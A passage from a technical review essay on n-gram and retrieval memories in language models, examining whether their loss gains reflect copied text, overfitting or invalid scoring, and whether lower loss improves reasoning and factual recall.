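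Qu and colleagues used shuffled and random vectors as controls only when measuring how well the averages align with the hidden states. At the first of the two layers in the largest model, the cosine similarity was 0.31 for the real averages, 0.17 for shuffled ones and 0.01 for random tokens. Some of this alignment is inevitable because each average includes the current token's embedding, which is also the hidden state's starting value. They did not test whether adding the shuffled averages would also raise the scores.

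## Whether the gains come from text that repeats

An n-gram memory can lower a model's loss in two ways. It can improve the model's guesses about new sentences, because the same few words tend to follow "a cup of" in most people's writing. It can also let the model copy text. If the held-out text quotes a passage of *Moby-Dick* that is also in the memory's corpus, the memory can supply the quotation word by word. Average loss does not separate these two effects, so a small model that uses the memory only to copy can match a larger model's loss without getting any better at predicting new text.

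A small amount of copied text can have a large effect. In the invented example below, a plain network of 100 million parameters has a loss of 2.97 nats, as calculated earlier from the scaling law. Quotations make up 5% of the held-out tokens, and the memory helps only on those tokens.

| Held-out tokens | Share | Plain network | With the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 5% | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 95% | 2.92 | 2.92 |
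| Average | | 2.97 | 2.78 |

The average loss falls by 0.05 × 3.9, or about 0.2 nats. By the scaling law, a plain model would need about 225 million parameters to reach the same loss, so the hybrid gets a multiplier of 2.2 from reproducing quotations.

The 5% is plausible. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that more than 4% of the held-out text in standard datasets overlaps with the training text. One 61-word sentence occurred over 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Even after Kocur removed near-identical documents, 11% of the 13-token sequences in the held-out text also appeared in the training corpus, as did 1% of the 50-token sequences.

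Every n-gram memory relies on repetition to some extent, since a trigram table can't predict what follows a pair of words that wasn't in the text it was built from. But sequences of two or three words recur because of how language works, so a table that uses them is still predicting new text, while sequences of 13 or more tokens usually recur because somebody copied them.

### The NanoGPT record

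The NanoGPT Speedrun is a race to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, entrants use eight Nvidia H100 processors and aim for a loss of 3.28 nats on held-out web text from the FineWeb collection. Nearly a hundred records since May 2024 had brought the time down from 45 minutes to 39.9 seconds. In October 2026, Herman Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds with a count table.

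In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) uses the CPUs, which are mostly idle while the GPUs train the network, to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram in a corpus of 37 billion tokens. At each position the network receives the most common next tokens as hints, and it learns during training how much weight to give them. Brunborg describes the hints from long n-grams as rare but reliable, which agrees with the infini-gram findings on long matches.

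The held-out text contains passages from Revelation, *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, as well as a NASA explanation of the Van Allen belts. Each appears one to five times in the hint corpus, so the network itself probably never trained on them. The record-holding model copies these passages very accurately. Its loss on them is 0.03 to 0.19 nats, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 nats for a model without hints. The typical probability of the correct token is therefore 83% to 97% with hints and 1% to 3% without them.

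However, Brunborg says that most of the gain came from ordinary text and stock phrases, such as birthday wishes and the wording of advertisements. Stock phrases are partway between quotation and normal language, because people write them afresh but use nearly the same words every time.

The record measures how quickly a system reaches a set average loss, so a system that copies well can stop training sooner. Suppose again that 5% of the held-out tokens are quotations. If a plain model has an overall loss of 3.28 and a loss of 4 on the quotations, its loss on the remaining text is 3.24. If a hybrid has the same overall loss but a loss of 0.1 on the quotations, its loss on the remaining text is 3.45. Both reach the target, but the hybrid is 0.2 nats worse at predicting new text. The real difference is probably smaller, given how much of the gain came from short phrases. Measuring it would require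 scoring the finished models on text without long matches.

The race also doesn't compare the hybrid with a larger plain model, so the sixfold saving in time doesn't show how much larger a plain model would need to be to match it. Much of the saving may come from extra data. An earlier record-holder had added a learned bigram table, which cut the time by only 5%, from 104.9 seconds to 99.3. The 39.9-second record already included a learned n-gram table with 84.6 million rows. The hints probably saved so much more time because they summarise 37 billion tokens, far more than a network can train on in a few seconds.

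### RETRO and the claim of a tenfold gain

The dispute over copying is older than this record, and the fullest version of it concerns a system from 2021. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, presented RETRO, a transformer that consults a database of text as it goes along. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the text into chunks of 64 tokens.
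2. After each chunk, compute a vector for it with BERT, an older network that represents the meaning of a passage, and find the stored chunks with the nearest vectors.
3. Fetch these neighbours, each with the 64 tokens that came after it in its original document.
4. Pass them through a small second network, and let the main network attend to the result while it predicts the next chunk.

Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained plain models with 132 million to 7 billion parameters and a matching RETRO model for each. At test time, the database from which RETRO retrieves text held 1.75 trillion tokens. The gain from retrieval did not shrink as the models grew, and on some datasets it roughly equalled the gain from making the plain model ten times larger. The largest RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, beat the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 on most parts of the Pile. On two parts, mathematics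 problems and technical chat logs, it did no better than the plain 7-billion-parameter model.

One of their own results shows how far leaked text can distort such comparisons. They tested a smaller RETRO model on a set of Wikipedia articles, changing only the database:

| Database | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain model) | | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| A tenth of the full collection | 179 billion | 14.95 |
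| The full collection | 1.8 trillion | 3.92 |

A perplexity of 3.92 would be extraordinarily low for encyclopedia articles that were new to the model. Borgeaud and colleagues deleted the test articles from their copy of Wikipedia and removed any training document that shared most of its 13-token sequences with a test document, but they attribute the result partly to overlap that these filters missed. A filter that compares whole documents can easily miss an article pasted into a much longer web page.

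Borgeaud and colleagues also tried to measure how much of RETRO's gain came from overlap between the test and training data. For each test chunk, they found the ten nearest chunks in the training data and the longest run of tokens that the test chunk shared with any of them. Then they recomputed the loss without the chunks that had long shared runs. RETRO benefited more from overlap than the plain models did, but it still beat them on chunks that shared fewer than eight tokens in a row. It also did better on Wikipedia articles that people had written or heavily revised after the team collected its data. The team concluded that copying accounted for only a modest part of the gain.

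### Tracing the gain token by token

The weak point of this analysis is that it treats each chunk as a unit. A chunk of 64 tokens can share several seven-token phrases with its neighbours and still pass the strictest filter. Any gain on that chunk might come entirely from those phrases.

*On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's loss on individual tokens with retrieval on and off. The model was a rebuilt version of RETRO with about 425 million parameters and a database of 52 billion tokens. Retrieval lowered the loss by 11% overall, by 42% on computer code and by only 3% on Wikipedia.

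They measured each token's degree of overlap, n, as the length of the longest run of tokens that ends at that token and also occurs in a retrieved passage. Suppose the text is "she poured a cup of tea". If a retrieved passage contains "he ordered a cup of tea", the overlap for "tea" is 4. If the only mention of tea is in "tea grows in Assam", the overlap is 1. If no retrieved passage mentions tea, the overlap is 0.

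At an overlap of five, the model's loss was 6% of its loss on tokens with no overlap. Retrieval lowered the total loss at every overlap above zero, and it almost never did harm at an overlap of three or more. On tokens with no overlap, it slightly raised the total loss. Norlund and colleagues conclude that the gain comes "almost exclusively" from copying.

The overlap measure makes that conclusion look stronger than it is, because it includes the token being predicted. When the overlap is zero, the retrieved passages did not contain the right token, so it's no surprise that they didn't help. An overlap of 1 requires only that the right token appears somewhere in the retrieved text. A model that reads a passage about Assam and then correctly predicts "tea" in a different sentence has done more than copy. The results do undermine the eight-token threshold, though, because if a few shared tokens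 can lower the loss this much, a chunk with a seven-token match is not free of copying.

Much of the same team took a more direct approach in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues, 2023). They first measured how closely the drop in perplexity for each chunk correlated with the number of tokens it shared with the retrieved text, and with the similarity of the two texts' vectors. The rank correlation was 0.49 for shared tokens and 0.33 for vector similarity.

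They then switched the search method to BM25 without retraining the model. BM25, which dates from the 1990s, ranks passages by the words they share with the query, regardless of meaning, and gives rare words more weight.

| Search method | Perplexity | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 14.00 | |
| Similar vectors | 10.87 | 0.25 |
| Similar vectors, then re-ranked by BM25 | 10.46 | 0.29 |
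| BM25 | 8.95 | 0.45 |

Matching words thus gave almost twice the gain of matching meanings, even though the model had trained with neighbours chosen by meaning. This weakens the second view's objection that exact n-gram keys treat paraphrases as unrelated, because RETRO lost more by missing shared words than it gained from finding paraphrases. The result also means that finding better text to copy from can, by itself, lower the loss a good deal.

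Both experiments used a single model size and about a fortieth as much text as the original. The "no retrieval" model was trained with retrieval, which was then switched off, although Borgeaud and colleagues had found that such a model does about as well as an ordinary one.

### Larger models recite text too

A defender of n-gram memories can reply that ordinary writing contains repetition. Lawyers reuse contract clauses, programmers reuse code, and people quote the Bible. If the text a model processes in use repeats as much as the held-out text, the lower loss is a real gain.

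More importantly, larger plain models also gain by memorising. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested how much GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters could recite from their training text, the Pile. They gave each model the beginning of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model, choosing its most probable token each time, reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

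A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of memorised passages by 19 percentage points. To test whether larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of the difference must therefore come from memory of particular text.

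These percentages come from a sample chosen to include a lot of duplicated text, so they do not apply to ordinary documents. Using a random sample, the researchers estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. The share also depends on the length of the prompt. The same model reproduced 33% of the duplicate-heavy sample when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

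So part of the advantage of size comes from reciting text, and it would be unfair to dismiss the same ability in a hybrid. But the two recite different passages. The GPT-Neo models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies in the training text, and the share they reproduced rose steadily with the number of copies. A table can reproduce a passage that occurs only once, like those in Brunborg's hint corpus. The memory does best on repetition that is too rare for a network to learn. This is the long tail described in the first view, except that here it includes whole passages as well as names and facts.

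A fair test therefore has to remove repeated text for the plain models as well as the hybrids. If repetition increased the gains from size and from tables equally, removing it would leave the multiplier unchanged. The multiplier fell in Kocur's comparison, so the gains from tables apparently depended more on repetition than the gains from size did.

### Tables overfit when the training text repeats

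Repeated training text causes a different problem. Developers who run short of text often train on the same corpus several times. Plain networks usually tolerate a few passes well, but learned n-gram tables may not.

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Forking* an effect they found by accident while an AI agent was automatically modifying a small model to lower its held-out loss. With n-gram tables in the model, the training loss and the held-out loss fell together during the first pass over the text. As soon as the second pass began, the training loss kept falling while the held-out loss stalled or rose. The gap jumped again at the start of every further pass, so a graph of the two losses looks like a fork.

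The researchers reproduced the effect in a simpler eight-layer transformer with bigram and trigram tables, and in a DeepSeek-style model with Engram. Rare contexts contributed most of the gap. For example, "a mug of" might occur once in the training text, before "cocoa", and once in the held-out text, before "soup". Each pass over the training text makes "cocoa" more probable after "a mug of" and every other word less probable. If the probability of "soup" drops from 0.1 to 0.02, the loss on it rises from 2.3 nats to 3.9.

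A plain network has some protection against this. It uses the same parameters for "a mug of" and "a bowl of", so training on other phrases helps keep "soup" plausible. A table gives each phrase its own vector, so the model can fit each one separately.

To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues picked 2% of the trigram contexts at random and stopped training the model to predict what follows them after the first pass. During the second pass, the gap on these contexts grew by 0.007 nats, compared with 1.018 when the model trained on them normally, so training on the other 98% hardly affected them. In a model without tables, however, what the model learned about one context carried over to others. Over four passes, the probability of the continuations seen in training rose from 0.22 to 0.39 for the left-out contexts and to 0.41 for the rest.

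Freezing the tables after the first pass did not prevent the fork, because the backbone could keep fitting the distinct vectors already in the tables. Larger tables widened the gap, but more text made it much smaller. With about a billion tokens, twenty times the standard amount in these experiments, the gap was 0.13 nats after the second pass and 0.22 after the third, less than a tenth of the gap with the smallest corpora.

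Developers mostly train large models with a single pass over an enormous corpus, so the problem should be small at that stage. It could come back in fine-tuning, which often goes over a small collection several times. Yu and colleagues took a model with a trigram table and a small gap and trained it for five passes on each of three small collections. These were the final differences between held-out and training loss, in nats:

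| Text repeated | Table still training | Table frozen |
|---|---|---|
| More text like the original corpus | 2.46 | 0.34 |
| Code | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.16 |

The tables' learning rate was 128 times the backbone's, which may have made the overfitting worse. Even so, these results add to the doubts about multipliers based on training loss, such as the 2.5 from Huang and colleagues. They are also a problem for the first view, because a learned table overfits first on rare phrases, where it is supposed to help most. A count table avoids part of this problem, because counting the same corpus twice doubles every count and leaves the proportions unchanged.

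### Scores that are not probabilities

Some apparent gains come from scores that do not add up to 1, such as those of stupid backoff, rather than from better prediction. The error can easily go unnoticed because a program that measures loss needs the probability of only the correct token.

Hashed count tables are prone to giving scores that add up to more than 1, which makes the loss look too low. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, and the table is so crowded that almost every n-gram's row contains counts from other n-grams. The table then returns a score of 0.9 for every token. Looking up only the correct token gives a loss of 0.11 nats, which seems almost perfect. But the 1,000 scores add up to 900, and dividing by that total gives each token a probability of 0.001. The true loss is therefore 6.9 nats, the same as for blind guessing.

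A mixture can go wrong in a similar way if its weight depends on the answer. Suppose the network gives "milk" a probability of 0.8 and "water" 0.2, while the table gives them 0.3 and 0.7. A program that uses whichever model gave the correct token the higher probability will score 0.8 if the answer is "milk" and 0.7 if it is "water". No real predictor could assign both probabilities, because they add up to 1.5 and the total can't exceed 1.

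Both faults came up in Parameter Golf, a public contest in 2026 to improve a baseline language model. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, over a thousand people made more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks. A reviewer disallowed at least one entry with hashed n-gram caches because it did not rescale the probabilities correctly and used the correct token to decide how to mix them.

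The safeguard is to compute the probabilities for the whole vocabulary and check that they add up to 1. A weighted average of two valid probability distributions always passes if the program chooses the weight without looking at the answer. Input injection is even safer because the network's last step always rescales its scores to add up to 1. This applies to COUNT, Engram and Chorus.

### Measuring the gain by degree of overlap

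Researchers could measure how much a memory's gain depends on repetition by sorting the held-out tokens by overlap and computing a separate multiplier for each group. Kocur's comparison is a start, but it has only a few groups, sorts whole passages rather than individual tokens, and tests no backbone larger than 349 million parameters.

A better version would find, for each held-out token, the longest run of tokens just before it that also occurs in the memory's corpus. Tokens could then be grouped by the length of this match, for example up to 3 tokens, 4 to 12, and 13 or more. Because the match excludes the held-out token itself, long matches that lead to the wrong word are grouped with those that lead to the right one, which avoids the flaw in the RETRO analysis. Researchers would also count how many times the match occurs in the backbone's own training text, to separate copying from the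 benefit of extra data. Testing on text written after both corpora were complete would be a further check, though new documents can still quote old ones.

They could then score the models from the larger version of Kocur's experiment proposed earlier on these tokens, and calculate the equivalent sizes for each group. If the multiplier were 3 for the longest matches and 1 for the shortest, the hybrid would match a larger model only where it had something to copy. If the multiplier for the shortest matches stayed at, say, 1.3 as the backbone grew to 10 billion parameters, the table would also provide some of the benefit of a larger network on new sentences.

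## Whether lower loss carries over to knowledge and reasoning tasks

Most of the gains so far are drops in loss. But users want correct answers and working programs, and a hybrid can match a larger model's loss and still be worse at producing them.

Take an invented 40-token solution to a word problem, in which 39 tokens are routine wording and one is the result. Suppose a table has made a small hybrid slightly better than a larger plain model at the wording, while the larger model is much better at the sum:

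| Model | Loss on each routine token | Probability of the correct result | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger plain model | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| Small hybrid | 0.46 | 0.2 | 0.49 |

The average losses are equal, but the larger model gets the answer right four times as often.

Loss also doesn't measure how a model's mistakes affect what it writes next. When loss is measured, the model receives the correct text up to each position, so one bad prediction does not affect the next. When the model writes a solution, it continues from its own output, so a single wrong token can ruin everything that follows. If one token in 2,000 does this, 61% of 1,000-token solutions avoid such an error. If one in 1,000 does, only 37% avoid it, yet the average loss would hardly change.

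### Lower loss without better writing or reasoning

The clearest evidence that a model's loss can improve without its abilities improving comes from studies of the nearest-neighbour models of Khandelwal and colleagues, which search a datastore for similar contexts. Later researchers tested whether these models' lower perplexity also brings better writing and reasoning.

In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) used a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model tuned on Wikipedia articles. A datastore made from the same articles lowered its perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. They then gave the model the first 100 tokens of 5,000 held-out passages and had it write the next 150, with and without the datastore. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the text written without the datastore 51% of the time. Automatic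 quality measures also showed no clear winner.

The datastore had raised the probability of the correct token at only 42% of positions and lowered it at the other 58%. Average loss still improved, because output mixing limits the penalty on each token but not the gain. But the memory had a quarter of the weight, and drawing a token from such a mixture is the same as drawing it from the memory alone a quarter of the time. Over 150 tokens, that gives the memory's bad suggestions nearly 40 chances to enter the text. (The model skipped the least likely tokens when writing, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.)

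Wang, Song and colleagues also found that the memory's predictions became uncertain faster than the network's as the text got longer. They suspect that the model's own writing resembles the stored articles less and less, so the search finds worse matches. However, this was a weak model, and both versions made blunders such as describing a person born in 1584 as alive in 1742. The three raters agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

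Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, repeated the test with stronger networks of seven to eight billion parameters and 22 datasets. They built one datastore from 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another from 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks. These are their results for two of the three networks, with perplexity in the first two rows and scores in the rest:

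| Test | Llama-2 7B | With general text | With textbooks | Llama-3 8B | With general text | With textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 10.63 | 9.74 | 11.33 | 9.70 | 9.32 | 10.37 |
| Mathematics textbooks | 7.90 | 8.75 | 7.23 | 5.36 | 6.03 | 5.22 |
| Tone of customer reviews | 74.6 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 79.1 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.2 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 23.0 |
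| HotpotQA (combining two facts) | 22.7 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| MMLU | 39.2 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 42.7 | 42.3 | 42.5 |
| GSM8K | 14.8 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| BBH | 30.7 | 32.1 | 30.8 | 39.7 | 39.0 | 39.9 |

With textbooks in their memory, the networks predicted textbook text better but did not get better at solving word problems. Most of the drops in score were under a point and a few scores rose, so it is safer to say that the lower perplexity did not improve reasoning than to conclude, as Geng and colleagues do, that the memory harms it. The memory helped with some simpler tasks, such as judging the tone of a review, though at least one of those successes was luck, because the search had found cheerful but irrelevant sentences in a mathematics textbook.

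### How a model can find the right fact and still answer wrongly

The hybrid makes mistakes because the search looks for contexts similar to the current one, whether or not they help answer the question. For example, one HotpotQA question asks which actor starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*. The plain model correctly answered Don S. Davis. With the search returning only passages about the *Stargate* cast, the hybrid wrongly answered Michael Shanks.

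Another question was how many instruments there are in total, given three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The plain model correctly answered 11. The hybrid answered 10 after its search returned text that also came before a number, such as the completion time in a scheduling problem.

Better search would fix only part of the problem. Geng and colleagues gave Llama-3 8B a datastore that contained the test questions and their answers, so the correct answer was always among the nearest neighbours.

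| Test | Perplexity alone | With the answers stored | Score alone | With the answers stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 255.8 | 9.4 | 55.8 | 95.6 |
| Natural Questions | 112.6 | 8.9 | 23.6 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA | 158.3 | 8.2 | 25.1 | 49.9 |

Once the n-gram memory contained the HotpotQA answers, perplexity on the benchmark fell to a nineteenth of its previous value, but the model still earned only about half of the possible score.

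Mixing the memory's output probabilities with the network's can lower the loss without correcting the model's answer. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to a wrong answer and 0.05 to the right one, while the memory assigns 0.1 to the wrong answer and 0.6 to the right one. With a fifth of the weight on the memory, the mixture assigns 0.42 to the wrong answer and 0.16 to the right one. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.0 nats to 1.8, but the model still answers wrongly because the wrong answer is still more probable.

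Giving the memory more weight would correct this example but make others worse. Geng and colleagues tuned the weight on sample questions from OpenBookQA and HotpotQA, using the datastore of general text, and found that the best value was close to zero.

These results apply most directly to other memories that use output mixing, such as infini-gram. COUNT and Engram use input injection, so they could do better.

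### Memories that improve factual recall

A network can make much better use of retrieved text when that text is part of the prompt. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built a store of 1.4 trillion tokens and placed the three most relevant 256-word passages before every question. Unlike an n-gram table, this system searches by meaning and gives the network whole passages instead of likely next words, and the network needs extra computation to process them.

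| Test | Llama-2 7B alone | With the store | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 77.0 | +12.9 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | +8.0 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 49.3 | +3.5 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 39.4 | +2.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter network beat the plain 13-billion-parameter one on the two tests of factual knowledge with less than a tenth of the store. It never beat the larger network on the two exams, which require more reasoning, even with the full store.

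The quality of the network also mattered more on the exams. Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters stayed near chance on both, with or without the store, while OLMo models, trained on more and better text, improved. On plain factual questions, the two families followed similar curves. Applying a passage to a harder question apparently takes a more capable network than copying a fact out of it. Shao and colleagues point out that the store lacked many relevant textbooks and medical papers, which may explain part of the difference.

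To check for copied text, they discarded every passage that shared eight consecutive words with the text the model had to predict. Much of the improvement in perplexity disappeared, but scores on Natural Questions barely changed. Copying therefore explained much of the drop in loss but little of the gain in factual recall.

A memory can also store facts as parameters. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, describe a design from Apple that fetches a small piece of network to suit the topic:

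1. Sort 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by topic, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeat until there are four levels.
2. Give each group a block of trainable parameters, with larger blocks for broader topics. The main experiments use the top three levels.
3. For each document or question, find the matching group at each level and attach its block to the network's feed-forward layers.
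4. Train the blocks on text, so that only documents on a block's topic change it.

This memory uses the topic of the whole text as its lookup key, while an n-gram table uses only the last few words. The parameters this memory fetches also take part in the network's computation, whereas an n-gram table just returns a vector.

In the main test, a network of 160 million parameters used 18 million extra parameters at a time, fetched from a bank of 4.6 billion. As a control, Pouransari and colleagues replaced the fetched blocks with a single general block of the same size, used for every text. In the table below, "specific" covers trivia, school science and everyday physical facts, and "common" mostly covers reading comprehension and working out what pronouns refer to.

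| Model | Training tokens | Wikipedia perplexity | Specific knowledge | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million, plain | 1.1 trillion | 17.2 | 34.1 | 45.9 |
| 160 million, general block | 2.2 trillion | 16.7 | 35.7 | 47.9 |
| 160 million, fetched blocks | 2.2 trillion | 14.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 |
| 410 million, plain | 1.1 trillion | 13.9 | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| 410 million, plain | 2.2 trillion | 13.8 | 41.1 | 53.2 |

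With fetched blocks, the small network nearly matches a network more than twice its size in perplexity and specific knowledge. In common knowledge it is still 3.6 points behind, or 4.5 if the larger network gets the same amount of training. The two models therefore have almost the same loss but different abilities, as the view of size as computation predicts. The control also supports this view, since fetching the right block accounts for 4.6 of the 6.2 points gained in specific knowledge but only 0.8 of the 2.8 gained in common knowledge.

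The perplexity figures slightly overstate the memory's benefit, because the system chose its blocks using the whole Wikipedia article, including the part it still had to predict. On the question tasks, it chose them using only the question.

Adding memories to three already trained networks from other companies had a similar effect. Scores for specific knowledge rose by 3.9 points in each. Scores for common knowledge rose by 0.6 points in the smallest network and fell by 1.8 and 1.3 points in the other two, perhaps because their makers had trained them on better text than Apple used for the memories. Pouransari and colleagues did not test mathematics or programming, and left the network's reasoning to future work.

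### A memory that is itself a large network

In *Memory Decoder* (2025), Cao and colleagues introduced a faster substitute for nearest-neighbour search. They train a separate transformer to imitate the search's predictions, then mix its output with the main network's. Adding a half-billion-parameter memory made a 1.5-billion-parameter network take 1.28 times as long to run as it did alone, compared with 2.17 times for an actual search.

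Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, enlarged the memory to 6.9 billion parameters and trained it on 300 billion tokens. They attached it to networks from the Pythia family and averaged the scores on 17 tests:

| Model | Total parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million, plain | 0.4 billion | 29.86 |
| 410 million with the memory | 7.3 billion | 37.34 |
| 6.9 billion, plain | 6.9 billion | 36.30 |
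| 6.9 billion with the memory | 13.8 billion | 37.79 |
| 12 billion, plain | 12 billion | 37.24 |

A network with 410 million parameters thus seems to match one 29 times its size, but its memory is a full transformer that processes the whole context. The hybrid therefore does about as much computation as a plain model with 7.3 billion parameters, and it scores one point higher than the plain 6.9-billion-parameter model.

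Even that point may not come from the way the memory works. The memory started as a copy of the finished 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia and then trained on another 300 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues do not report how a plain copy would have scored after the same extra training. They did run this control for memories specialised in biology and law, where imitating a search helped. Attached to a 1.7-billion-parameter network, the biology memory scored 23.2, against 13.0 for an ordinary network with matched training, and the law memory scored 30.8, against 29.1.

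None of the 17 general tests covers mathematics or programming, and some are too hard for these models. The plain 12-billion-parameter Pythia scored 25.7 on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25. The average is therefore a poor measure of reasoning. Looking up an entry in an n-gram table also takes almost no compute, so results from a memory that needs 17 times the backbone's parameters on every token don't show whether a small model with an n-gram memory can match a much larger one.

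### What a larger network adds

All of these memories help more with facts than with anything else. That would be enough for a small model to match a larger one if the larger model's advantage were mostly that it knows more facts.

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, removed the least useful weights from models of 13 to 33 billion parameters and recorded how many they could remove before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value.

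| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 30% |
| Other factual questions from memory (WebQuestions) | 40% |
| Trivia with a helpful passage in the prompt | 50% |
| Natural Questions with a helpful passage | 60% |
| Learning a simple rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Questions where the passage contradicts known facts | 70% |

Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared separately trained models of different sizes. As a network shrinks, it loses facts first and keeps much of its ability to use the prompt, which is encouraging for storing the facts outside the network. But copying an answer from a passage, or learning to separate two groups of points, is much easier than a long calculation. The experiment doesn't show how soon a shrinking network loses the ability to do long calculations.

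Mixtures of experts provide a related test, because extra experts, like an n-gram table, mainly add storage. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained networks on two artificial tasks, memorising a phone book and finding the shortest path through a new graph of 50 points.

How many phone numbers a model could memorise depended on its total parameters. A mixture-of-experts model that used only 42 million parameters per token beat an ordinary network with ten times as many. When the task was to find shortest paths, adding experts helped little, while widening the network helped consistently. The researchers also proved that a one-layer transformer needs a minimum width to solve certain path problems, however many experts it has. Real models have dozens of layers, so the proof is only suggestive for them.

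Models trained on ordinary text and mathematics showed the same division. Scores on factual questions followed total parameters, while scores on common sense and mathematics depended more on the parameters used per token. But when Jelassi and colleagues compared models with equal perplexity, and therefore equal loss, the mixture-of-experts models knew more facts and reasoned about as well as ordinary networks.

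Later work is less favourable to added storage. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained mixture-of-experts models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, the loss on ordinary text kept falling and TriviaQA scores kept rising, but scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, rose at first and then sometimes fell. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more parameters per token were better at mathematics. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering closed this gap.

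A shortage of text may be part of the reason. Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting the parameters in all the experts, while factual recall kept improving as the model gained parameters for the same text. Roberts and colleagues found a similar difference in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025). Compared with the model that had the lowest overall loss for a fixed amount of computation, the best model for factual questions was larger, and the best model for code was trained on more text.

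An n-gram table adds capacity with even less computation than an expert. If the pattern seen with experts carries over, a table should improve factual recall more than its effect on loss suggests, and reasoning less. There is little evidence from n-gram hybrids themselves. Kocur's hybrids did about as well on the Polish fact quiz as their loss would predict. COUNT saved less computation when Magnusson and colleagues evaluated it on the answers to test questions than when they evaluated it on ordinary text.

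### Why learned tables may still help with reasoning

Engram is the main exception, since it improved on a plain model with the same total parameters and computation by as much on reasoning and mathematics as on knowledge. The Qwen team also saw gains in mathematics when they added a table to a fixed network, but not when the table replaced experts.

Lower loss alone should improve reasoning somewhat. The Qwen team reduced loss by 0.044 nats by adding a table. At the rate found earlier for DeepSeek's plain models, that reduction would raise the BBH score by 2.7 points, well over half of the 4.2-point gain the team measured. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from different models, but it leaves only a modest gain to explain for Qwen, unlike for Engram.

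The evidence is mixed for Cheng and colleagues' explanation that the table frees the early layers for other work. Engram's results on long texts support it, but the Qwen team's success with a table at layer 25 counts against it.

Perhaps the table's learned vectors give later layers more information about a phrase, such as "least common multiple", than those layers would have computed themselves, without saving them any computation. This could help at layer 25 as well, provided that enough layers remain to use the vector. It would also explain why nearest-neighbour memories help so little with reasoning, since they change the final probabilities and give the network nothing to compute with. This explanation fits the published results somewhat better than freed depth does, but nobody has tested the two against each other.

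Recall may also help a model score well on these benchmarks. School word problems come in a limited number of types, and competition problems often depend on a known formula or trick. Jelassi and colleagues compared accuracy on problems from the training text with accuracy on new ones. Above 159 million parameters, the gap was wider for mixture-of-experts models than for ordinary networks, so the mixtures evidently used some of their extra storage to memorise problems. Engram may do the same, since it did much worse at mathematics without its table.

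Problems with newly invented terms and rules would help show whether the gain comes from recall or from better processing. If a puzzle defines a made-up operation called "blenting" and the model has to blent 7 and 12, no stored phrase contains the method. A gain that persisted on such puzzles would have to come from better processing, whether through freed layers or better vectors. If the gain disappeared, recall would be the more likely explanation for the benchmark scores.

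### Small hybrids against much larger models

None of the controlled studies by Kocur, Magnusson and colleagues, DeepSeek or the Qwen team shows a small network with an n-gram memory matching a plain model several times its size on reasoning, mathematics or programming. The 400-million-parameter hybrid of Huang and colleagues matched a billion-parameter model in training loss, which is a much weaker result than matching it on those tasks.

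Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash come closer to showing that a small model with an n-gram memory can match a much larger one, since each roughly matches a larger, older model. But neither is small, and their makers changed many other things besides the n-gram table.

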